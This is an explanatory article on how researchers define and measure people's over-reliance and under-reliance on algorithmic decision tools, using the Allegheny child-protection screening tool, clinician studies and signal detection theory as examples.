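# Over-reliance and under-reliance on algorithmic decision tools: how each is measured and why they need separate training

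## What are over-reliance and under-reliance?

A decision tool is software that gives advice, in the form of a prediction, score or recommendation, to a person who makes the final decision. Loan officers, recruiters, doctors and judges all use such tools. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at a child protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. Since August 2016, the screeners have had the much-studied Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records about the people in a report to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The model behind the score estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of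 Human Services, 2024).

Screeners sometimes see a label instead of a numerical score. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects the option not to investigate. Intake supervisors can overrule either default, and regularly do. Allegheny County DHS's public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* presents the tool as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement for it.

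### The four combinations

Suppose a report gets the high-risk label. The label may be right or wrong, and the staff may go along with it or not.

| | Staff follow the label and investigate | Staff reject the label and do not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **The label is right:** the child is in serious danger | Correct decision | Wrong decision: under-reliance |
| **The label is wrong:** the child is safe | Wrong decision: over-reliance | Correct decision |

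Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the same four cases in general form. They use "reliance" to mean what the person observably does with the advice, and an override is a final decision that differs from it. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows right advice and keeps to their own judgement when the advice is wrong. Every override of a flawless tool is therefore a mistake. When there are only two options, someone who always relied on the tool appropriately would never make a wrong decision, however poor the tool.

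Both errors also occur in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives an example of under-reliance in which a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to deaths. An example of over-reliance is a physician who would have found a cancer unaided but misses it after accepting wrong advice. The table has a limit when applied to diagnosis, because a doctor who rightly rejects the AI's diagnosis can still make a different wrong one.

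Over-reliance and under-reliance are harder to define when a tool gives only a score. A score of 15 is not a recommendation, so a screener can't clearly follow or reject it. The score also isn't wrong just because the child stays at home, since it only gave a probability. Before anyone can count errors, they have to choose a cut-off and treat scores above it as advice to investigate. The county's protocols do roughly this for the highest and lowest scores, but not for those in between.

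### Single decisions and overall habits

The table classifies each decision separately. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines both errors as mistakes on a single task. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a broader definition, which compares a person's overall level of reliance with the level a fully rational decision-maker would show. A person over-relies if their level is higher and under-relies if it is lower, whatever happened in a particular case.

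The two usages can give different answers about the same person. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time and a person working without it is right half the time. Under an older definition from automation research, which Schemmer and colleagues discuss, it is appropriate for this person to always follow the tool. In a hundred cases, the person would probably accept about one mistake. That mistake counts as over-reliance when each case is judged separately, even though the person's overall habit of following the tool is appropriate.

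If a tool's mistakes are random, Schemmer and colleagues point out, nobody can detect them, and the best a person can do is follow whichever performs better on average, their own judgement or the tool's. If some mistakes are systematic, a person may learn to recognise them, and then it makes sense to judge each case afresh. A case-by-case count of over-reliance and under-reliance therefore records outcomes, but it does not establish that the person was careless or that anyone could have done better with the information available.

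### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later work still builds on, Lee and See distinguish trust in a tool, which is an attitude, from reliance on it, which is a behaviour, though people often treat the two as one thing. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Intentions and practical constraints come between trust and reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on.

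People can also rely on advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer and colleagues mention a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but concludes that the advice is still the best option available. Some of the Allegheny screeners were in a comparable position. In interviews that Allegheny County DHS summarises, they described feeling pressured to follow the tool or reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, and these experiences lowered their trust. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

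A child protection screener can trust a risk score completely and still have good grounds for a different decision, which is another reason to distinguish trust from reliance. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) observe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the tool assesses one kind of risk, while the screener must also weigh what the caller said, recent investigations and available resources.

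Researchers cannot measure over-reliance or under-reliance with a trust questionnaire alone; they need a record of people's decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, makes the same point about self-reports in general. People can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them, and that doesn't show how they would treat its mistakes.

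### Where the terms come from

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant relying on automation too much, and disuse meant neglecting or underusing it. Abuse meant designers or managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on the people operating it. The terms over-reliance and under-reliance come directly from misuse and disuse.

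Lee and See treated misuse and disuse as two forms of inappropriate reliance. Their examples of too much trust are an Airbus A320 whose pilots did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed it, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. Their example of too little trust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits. The review is subtitled "Designing for appropriate reliance", but as Schemmer and colleagues note, Lee and See illustrate inappropriate reliance and never define the appropriate kind. The competing definitions of the past two decades are partly attempts to supply that missing definition. They also reflect a shift in focus from automation such as autopilots, which act by themselves until someone intervenes, to decision tools, which do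 nothing until someone acts on their advice.

"Automation bias," a term Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined in 1996, is the habit of using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. It can cause errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to disregard a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can make mistakes.

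De-Arteaga and colleagues call these opposing phenomena and note that researchers have mostly studied them in different settings. Work on automation bias has concentrated on cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a person could in principle find out the truth at the time. Researchers have studied algorithm aversion mainly in forecasts of sales, students' grades or defendants' behaviour, where some uncertainty is unavoidable and every forecaster will sometimes be wrong. Because the tasks differ, comparing results from the two literatures does not by itself show which error is more common.

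Automation bias is one possible explanation of over-reliance, and algorithm aversion is one possible explanation of under-reliance, but each error can also have other causes. For instance, a person may accept wrong advice after checking it carefully and finding no problem.

### Advice at once, or after an initial answer

Experimenters present advice in two main ways. In a concurrent design, the person sees the case and the advice together and makes one decision. In a sequential design, the person records an initial answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

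*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical sequential design. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they predicted and rated their confidence again. Psychologists call this design a judge-advisor system and used it to study human advice before anyone applied it to software.

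Schemmer and colleagues favour recording an initial answer because, without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether a participant who gives the same wrong answer as the tool was misled by it or would have given that answer anyway. Schoeffer and colleagues object to this sequential arrangement because many real decisions involve no separate human judgement before the advice arrives, and because people may cling to a first answer once they have committed to it. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a sequential arrangement and 4 used a concurrent one (some used both). The Allegheny hotline is closer to the concurrent arrangement, because screeners gather the facts of the call, generate the score and then decide, without recording a first decision.

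Whether people over-rely or under-rely on a tool may depend on the choice they face. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) compared two sets of experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for three quarters of a second. In one set, the students saw an automated detector's answer before giving their own. They erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, and this pattern held whether the detector's accuracy was 60%, 75% or 90%. In the other set, the students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine a small reward. Even among those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

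Seeing the advice before deciding therefore seemed to lead to misuse, and seeing it afterwards to disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues call this evidence indirect, and the comparison is loose because the first group made a decision about every photograph, while the second made a single choice about whose record to bet on. The 27% also includes photographs that the students would have misjudged without help, an ambiguity that an initial answer removes. Later work fits the pattern, though. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises studies in which people who saw the recommendation first tended to anchor on it. Deciding first reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations, but experts who decided first also made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

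### Two puzzles

This counting requires an answer key, the outcomes or labels that determine which advice and decisions were right. In a laboratory, the right answers can be known for certain. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and the researchers who assembled the reviews knew which were fake because they had paid people to write them. In child protection, the key is usually a recorded event, such as placement in foster care, used as a proxy for the harm a screener wants to prevent, but the event and the harm do not always coincide.

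Even with a perfect answer key, over-reliance and under-reliance can move in opposite directions. Imagine a tool that gives right advice in 80 cases out of 100 and wrong advice in 20. A group of users accepts 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones, making 24 wrong decisions. After a warning that the tool is fallible, the group accepts only 10 of the wrong recommendations but rejects 20 of the right ones. Over-reliance has dropped by more than a third, but wrong decisions have risen to 30. A study that reported only over-reliance would record a success. Researchers need a way to tell whether people have become better at recognising bad advice or merely warier of all advice.

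If the answer key is imperfect, a decision recorded as an error may be correct. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. They did not object to algorithms in principle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on historical data and lacked knowledge of the family's situation. An evaluator who checked their decisions against later foster placements might count many of them as under-reliance. But Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, argue that some such overrides will be correct about the danger to the child and wrong only about the recorded event. We cannot tell which overrides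 those are from the caseworkers' explanations, because people can give a sensible-sounding reason for a bad decision as easily as for a good one.

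## How do experiments count each error?

To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers have to choose which decisions count as errors and what total to divide them by. Studies differ in these choices, and either error can look larger in the same set of decisions depending on which choices are made.

Suppose a person decides 100 yes/no cases. For each one, they record an initial answer, see a tool's advice and then give a final answer. Assume for now that the answer key is correct.

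| Tool's advice | Initial answer | Cases | Switches to the tool's answer | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | – | 45 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | – | 0 | 12 |

The person was right 63 times before seeing the advice and 72 times afterwards. The tool was right 70 times.

### Agreement and switching

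The simplest measure is the agreement fraction:

- agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases

The agreement fraction here is 78/100, or 78%. But 57 of those 78 answers already matched the advice before the person saw it, so a high agreement fraction may only mean that the person and the tool tend to reach the same conclusions.

The switch fraction leaves out those 57 cases and looks only at initial disagreements:

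- switch fraction = initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

The person disagreed with the tool 43 times and switched 21 times, a switch fraction of 49%. This measures a response to advice but ignores whether the advice was right. A second person with the same initial answers could accept right advice in only 6 of the 25 cases and wrong advice in 15 of the 18, and still have the same agreement fraction (78%) and switch fraction. Their right answers would fall from 63 to 54, while the first person's rise to 72.

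Accuracy distinguishes these two people, but blindly following a tool also raises accuracy if the tool is better than its user, as Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues point out in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). In the example, someone who accepted all the advice would score 70, only two points below the person who accepted it selectively. Some studies therefore report accuracy for the initial disagreements alone, which is 27/43 (63%) for the first person and 9/43 (21%) for the second. This better measures how well someone handles conflicting advice, but it still combines the two errors in one number.

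### Two sets of error rates

The obvious way to separate the errors is to divide each by the number of opportunities the tool provided:

- over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice = 18/30 = 60%
- under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 10/70 = 14%

In 12 of the 18 cases where the person accepted bad advice, they had already reached the same wrong answer, so these figures don't by themselves show that accepting bad advice is the person's main problem. Someone who never looked at the tool would still have an over-reliance rate of 12/30, or 40%, and an under-reliance rate of 25/70, or 36%.

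Schemmer and colleagues object to all-cases rates for this reason. They see a moral difference between a tool talking someone into a mistake and a person who could not have solved the case anyway. Their own two measures use only the cases in which the initial answer and the advice conflict:

- relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the initial answer was wrong and the advice right = 15/25 = 60%
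- relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the initial answer was right and the advice wrong = 12/18 = 67%

Subtracting each from 100% gives the matching error rate. Under-reliance is now 40% and over-reliance 33%, so their order has reversed even though the decisions are the same. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list a third version that divides the number of errors of each type by all 43 initial disagreements.

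| What the errors are divided by | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice; all right advice | 18/30 = 60% | 10/70 = 14% |
| Wrong advice after a right initial answer; right advice after a wrong one | 6/18 = 33% | 10/25 = 40% |
| All initial disagreements | 6/43 = 14% | 10/43 = 23% |

Two papers may therefore report 33% and 60% over-reliance for identical behaviour. An organisation that wants to know how often its staff fail to catch bad advice needs the all-cases rate, because a mistake does the same damage whether the person or the tool made it first. The relative measures are better suited to designing a training course, which requires knowing how people respond when the advice contradicts them.

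The relative measures also have drawbacks. They exclude the 12 cases in which the person and the tool were both wrong, the largest group of wrong final answers in the example. Some of these cases may still involve reliance, since advice that confirms a mistake can stop a person from rechecking the answer. The remaining groups are also small. With 18 cases, a single decision changes the over-reliance rate by more than five percentage points.

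Relative measures can be misleading in studies of training because they depend on which cases a person gets wrong at first, and a good course may change that. Suppose a course teaches someone to solve ten of the 25 cases unaided, all ones where they would have taken the tool's advice anyway. They still reject right advice ten times, but now out of 15 cases. Their under-reliance rate rises from 40% to 67%, even though they know more and reject no more advice than before. Anyone who compares relative measures before and after training should therefore report the raw counts too.

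The raw counts also settle whether the person adds anything to the tool. Schemmer and colleagues show that a person and a tool together beat the tool alone if the person corrects more wrong advice than the right advice they throw away:

- relative self-reliance × cases of wrong advice after a right initial answer > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases of right advice after a wrong initial answer

In the example, 12 is greater than 10, so the final score is 72, compared with the tool's 70. The rule assumes that people keep their answer when the tool agrees with it.

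In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged 16 hotel reviews each. The researchers chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, although the tool was normally 86% accurate. Participants who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. When the tool also highlighted the words behind its prediction, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, an increase on the edge of statistical significance, and relative self-reliance barely changed.

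Participants without highlighting kept their first answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong and about 70% of the time when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues read the 72% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but the similar rates make that doubtful. The participants' high self-reliance may have little to do with discernment, the ability to follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

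### When the answer is a number

Switching is too crude a notion when people estimate a price or a probability, because they can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

- weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

If someone first estimates 40, the tool's estimate is 60 and the person settles on 45, the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Some researchers instead report the weight of own estimate, which is the remaining distance to the advice divided by the original distance, here 15/20, or 0.75.

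Neither number measures whether the person moved too far or not far enough. A weight of 0.25 is too low if the true value was 50, which makes the ideal weight 0.5, and too high if the true value was 42, which makes it 0.1. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate. Because the formula uses absolute distances, moving away from the advice to 35 gives the same 0.25 as moving the same distance towards it. For yes/no answers, the weight can only be 0 or 1 when the person and the tool disagree at first, so it adds no information to the switch fraction.

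### Counting without an initial answer

To calculate the relative measures, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without the tool. If they didn't ask, they can look at how people decide the same cases unaided.

We can extend the 100-case example by adding a comparable group that decides the same cases without the tool. On the 30 cases where the tool is wrong, the unaided group makes 12 errors and the group with the tool makes 18. The advice has therefore led the assisted group to get 6 of the 18 answers wrong that would otherwise have been right, which is the 33% found earlier. On the 70 cases where the tool is right, the unaided group makes 25 errors and the assisted group makes 10, so 40% of the errors that the advice could have prevented remain.

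The comparison gives both relative error rates without recording anyone's first answer, but only for the group as a whole. It also assumes that right advice never leads anyone to abandon a right answer and that wrong advice never leads anyone to correct a wrong one.

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers used a design of this kind in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022). They asked 132 online workers to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. In each of four rounds, the workers saw the AI's suggestions for 48 photographs, then sorted 16 without them. Everyone saw the same photographs in a random order, so the researchers had answers for each photograph from people with and without help. Each worker used one of three AI classifiers, one worse than an unaided person, one about equal and one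 better.

Accuracy improved with all three and came close to a theoretical ceiling, calculated by counting a photograph as correct if either the unaided person or the AI got it right. That leaves little room for either error. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues concluded that participants showed no automation bias. But their test was lenient, because it compared participants with someone who always accepts the AI's answer, and a person can be misled fairly often without always accepting it. The conditions were also favourable, because people are good at recognising everyday objects and participants learned the right answer after every photograph.

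Nobody could reliably reach that ceiling, since it requires knowing whether the person or the AI is right each time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses a more realistic benchmark, the best result possible from combining the information in the person's own predictions and the AI's. But to calculate it, researchers again need to know what the person would have predicted alone.

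A comparison with unaided people can also change how we interpret a result. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model was especially unsure. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong.

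Xu and colleagues take this difference as evidence of over-reliance. But if over-reliance had been the main effect, people should have done worse with the model than without it on the questions it got wrong, and on average they did not. Some people may have been misled while others were helped, perhaps because the model's second suggestion was correct, and a group average cannot separate these two effects.

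Researchers can also use a model to estimate the answer a person would have given before seeing advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest generating these initial answers with a simulated person, built from decisions that people made without advice. They also mention that Tejeda and colleagues have treated reliance as a latent construct, which researchers infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) similarly represents AI assistance as a change to the person's own decision model. These methods don't change the task, but the accuracy of their error rates depends on the accuracy of the model.

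### What asking for an initial answer does

Recording a first answer makes both errors much easier to count, but it also changes the behaviour being counted, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. People who have already worked through a case are better prepared to judge the advice, which may reduce over-reliance, but anchoring on their first answer may increase under-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues think this anchoring could help explain why relative AI reliance was so low in their hotel-review experiment.

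The method therefore probably pushes the two error rates in opposite directions, which matters most when someone applies a laboratory result to a workplace. A 70% under-reliance rate among people who committed to an answer first is weak evidence about Allegheny's call screeners, who don't do so. It is better evidence about a radiologist who writes a report before consulting an AI as a second reader.

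### What published experiments measure

Raees and Papangelis searched two research databases for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Of 729 search results, 22 papers qualified. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate, eight of those also reported an under-reliance rate, and none reported an under-reliance rate alone. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has "somewhat" overlooked under-reliance.

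Labelling explains part of the imbalance, but not all of it. Ten of the 22 studies reported relative AI reliance, the inverse of under-reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance, the inverse of over-reliance. Counting these and other names for the two errors, the review's list shows that 21 studies measured over-reliance and 17 measured under-reliance. Four studies measured only over-reliance, and none measured only under-reliance.

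A more serious limitation is that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people, mostly paid online workers. The average study had about 309 participants. They classified birds, solved mazes, predicted incomes and, in some cases, prescribed drugs. Seven studies used a simulated AI. Half of the papers list unrepresentative participants or tasks as a limitation.

Using lay participants directly affects the measures. Novices' initial answers are often wrong, so they have many chances to under-rely and few chances to over-rely by abandoning a right answer. Experts are wrong less often and on harder cases, so their error rates could differ from novices' even if both groups were equally willing to follow advice.

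### Second opinions in medicine

Two of the review's 22 studies are exceptions in using domain experts or experienced AI users, and one of those comes from a group in Milan led by Federico Cabitza. The group has since pooled several of its experiments with clinicians. Its approach starts with what it calls dominance, the power of a tool to change people's minds. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), split this into strength and orientation:

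- dominance strength = changed decisions ÷ all recommendations
- dominance orientation = (changes to a right answer − changes to a wrong answer) ÷ all changes

In the 100-case example, dominance strength is 21/100, or 0.21, and orientation is (15 − 6)/21, or 0.43. Orientation runs from −1, when every change is for the worse, to +1, when every change is for the better. A related measure, deference strength, counts only changes that end in agreement with the tool. These measures show how often a tool changes people's decisions and whether the changes help, but they don't count cases where someone should have changed their mind and did not. A person who rejects every piece of correct advice has a dominance strength of zero, and so does a person who never needed advice.

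Campagner and colleagues fill that gap with two odds ratios. The first, which they call automation bias, compares how often people give up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they keep it. The second, self-anchoring bias, compares how often people keep a wrong answer against right advice with how often they give it up. With N as the total number of cases:

- automation bias = [given up ÷ (N − given up)] ÷ [kept ÷ (N − kept)]
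- self-anchoring bias = [kept ÷ (N − kept)] ÷ [given up ÷ (N − given up)]

A value of 1 means that people make the error as often as they avoid it, and a higher value means that they make it more often than they avoid it. The person in the example scores 0.47 for automation bias and 0.63 for self-anchoring bias. Campagner and colleagues prefer these ratios to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance partly because the ratios use the whole sample, which the researchers expect to give more precise estimates.

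The measures were applied to more than 15,000 decisions from four experiments. Twelve radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans, 21 medical professionals read 20 heart traces, seven orthopaedists looked for fractures in 12 spinal X-rays, and 274 endoscopy specialists and trainees judged up to 90 short videos. All four used a sequential design. The AI was right between 70% and 80% of the time, depending on the experiment.

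| | MRI | Endoscopy | Heart traces | X-ray | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 71% | 81% | 79% | 72% | 79% |
| Decisions changed to match the AI | 3% | 7% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 1.90 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Agreement can be a misleading measure of reliance, as the MRI column shows. The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 71% of the scans, but they changed a diagnosis to match it on only 3%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they nearly always kept their own diagnosis.

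Across all four experiments, clinicians seldom gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong one and often kept a wrong diagnosis despite right advice. The pooled ratios convert to relative error rates of roughly one in six for over-reliance and two in three for under-reliance. With the all-cases rates, over-reliance is higher than under-reliance. The AI was wrong in roughly 20% of cases, and about 9% of all final decisions agreed with a wrong AI, so clinicians accepted nearly half of the wrong advice. They rejected only about 13% of the right advice. These conversions are approximate, but they show the same reversal as the 100-case example, this time with real clinicians.

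*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from largely the same data. It treats the endoscopy work as three separate experiments, making six in all, and combines the results statistically. When the AI contradicted clinicians, they kept their original answer 72% of the time. The paper concludes that under-reliance is "a more prevalent and consequential barrier" than over-reliance, and that this calls into question the usual treatment of over-reliance as the chief safety concern.

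The evidence for that is suggestive but limited. The two analyses share authors and data, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The pattern also varies by specialty. The orthopaedists showed no self-anchoring, and in two of the six experiments the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Cabitza and colleagues give two versions of the pooled self-anchoring odds ratio, about 2.0 in the summary table and about 1.75 in the text, though both indicate self-anchoring. Most importantly, every clinician committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the arrangement most likely to produce anchoring. The result may therefore apply well to AI second opinions but poorly to software that marks a scan before the doctor has looked at it.

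Both papers also report a single score for appropriate reliance. It counts the cases in which people switched to right advice, kept a right answer against wrong advice, or corrected an error they had shared with the AI. If the AI confirmed the clinician's answer and the clinician kept it, the case counts only if they became more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. A radiologist who is right and already as confident as the scale allows therefore lowers the score when the AI agrees. In the 100-case example, the score could be anywhere from 27% to 84%, depending only on how confidence changed.

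Campagner and colleagues put appropriate reliance at 51% for the pooled data, while Cabitza and colleagues put it at 28%. On the grading scale that Cabitza and colleagues propose, the first score is "very good" and the second is "poor". Different pooling methods cannot fully explain the gap, because the two papers also report different scores for the heart-trace experiment alone (52% and 17%), even though they describe the same formula.

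## How can more caution be told apart from better judgement?

A fall in over-reliance proves little unless we also know what happened to under-reliance, as the example of a warning in the first section showed. The same is true of a fall in under-reliance, which happens whenever people become more willing to follow advice, good or bad.

Even both rates together may not show whether a person has become more cautious or gained better judgement. Suppose a trainer tests someone on 100 yes/no cases in which the tool's advice contradicts the person's initial answer, and the tool is right in 60. Before a course on the tool's weaknesses, the person follows 80% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. Afterwards, they follow 65% and 50%.

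| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 48 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
| Wrong advice followed | 28 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Correct decisions | 60 | 59 |

Over-reliance has fallen by 20 percentage points and under-reliance has risen by 15.

### Signal detection theory

Psychologists and engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting a faint aircraft on a radar screen. An operator who reports more aircraft may be better at spotting them or just more willing to say yes. To find out which, researchers count both hits (reporting an aircraft that is there) and false alarms (reporting one that isn't).

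When researchers apply signal detection theory to reliance, they count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. The theory assumes that each recommendation seems more or less believable to a person, who follows it if it seems believable enough. Right advice seems more believable on average, but some wrong advice seems more believable than some right advice.

We can picture the overlap as two bell curves on a line, one for wrong advice and one, further to the right, for right advice. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point on the line above which the person follows advice, measured from midway between the peaks. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

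- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A d′ of 0 means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means the person generally tends to follow advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

Before the course, the person's d′ was 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32 and their c was −0.68. Afterwards, d′ was 0.39 and c was −0.19, so their criterion had changed a lot but their discernment had hardly changed. If d′ had stayed at 0.32 while the person became cautious enough to follow only half of the wrong advice, they would have followed 62% of the right advice. They actually followed 65%, a difference of one or two cases out of 60.

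A researcher could draw very different conclusions from the same course, depending on which figure they reported:

| Figure | Before | After | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 50% | The course works well |
| Under-reliance rate | 20% | 35% | The course does harm |
| Correct decisions | 60 | 59 | The course makes no difference |
| Rate of following right advice ÷ rate of following wrong advice | 1.14 | 1.30 | People tell good advice from bad much better |
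| d′ | 0.32 | 0.39 | People tell good advice from bad about as well as before |
| c | −0.68 | −0.19 | People are much more cautious |

More caution alone raises the ratio. Even if d′ had stayed at 0.32, the ratio would have risen to 1.25. It is the most tempting of the misleading figures because it uses both rates.

The course didn't teach much judgement, since it prevented eight cases of over-reliance but caused nine of under-reliance. The extra caution was still a net benefit if accepting wrong advice is more than 1.125 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

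### Limits of d′

A change in discernment (d′) is harder to detect than a change in caution (c). With 100 cases in each test, the standard error of the change in d′ is about 0.38, more than five times the change. For c, the change is 0.49 and the standard error is about 0.19. A small study could therefore show convincingly that a course had made someone more cautious, but not whether it had improved their judgement.

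The formulas also fail when someone follows all or none of the correct recommendations, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. In short tests, this changes the rates noticeably. For example, a person who rejects all eight wrong recommendations gets a false-alarm rate of 6% instead of zero.

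The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same width, which researchers cannot confirm from a single pair of rates. They can check their result with a measure that does not assume this, such as A′, which runs from 0.5 (no discernment) to 1 (perfect discernment). *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses A′ for recommender systems. In the training example, A′ also barely changes, rising from 0.61 to 0.63.

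A less obvious mistake is to calculate d′ from all cases instead of only those where the person and the tool initially disagreed. In the previous section's 100-case example, someone who never looked at the tool would then have a d′ of 0.62, well above the trained person's, even though that figure would measure only skill at the task.

### Signal detection in practice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied these formulas to disagreements between people and AI in ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

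Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People's discernment was close to that of the trained person in the example, but they were far more cautious. Their final answers were right in about 52% of disagreements, whereas the AI was right in about 62%, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong.

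The paper's abstract attributes the result to people's inability to tell right advice from wrong. But the tiebreakers' rates give a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than that of the people who received advice. Their c differs much more, at about −0.31. The comparison is rough, because in four of the datasets the researchers had to infer the rates from separate groups with and without advice. Still, it suggests that excessive caution accounts for much of the gap.

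Whether people need more willingness to take advice or more discernment about it depends on how accurate they and the tool are. In one set of hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people 51%, so Berger and colleagues' model implies that taking more advice would have helped a great deal. In a set of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, so advice could have matched the tiebreaker arrangement only if people had become much more discerning.

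If both errors are equally costly, standard theory gives the best criterion:

- best c = ln(cases of wrong advice ÷ cases of right advice) ÷ d′

For the trained person in the example, this is about −1.05. At that value, they would follow 89% of the right advice and about 80% of the wrong advice, and make 61 correct decisions. With discernment this weak, becoming more or less cautious would not get them much beyond the 60 correct decisions they could make by always following the tool.

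Papers can define "hit" and "criterion" differently. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. They counted a hit when someone correctly said the theme was present, regardless of what the AI had recommended. People who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say yes (a lower criterion) than people who had no AI, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d′). People who could explore the evidence but received no recommendation showed no significant shift in criterion.

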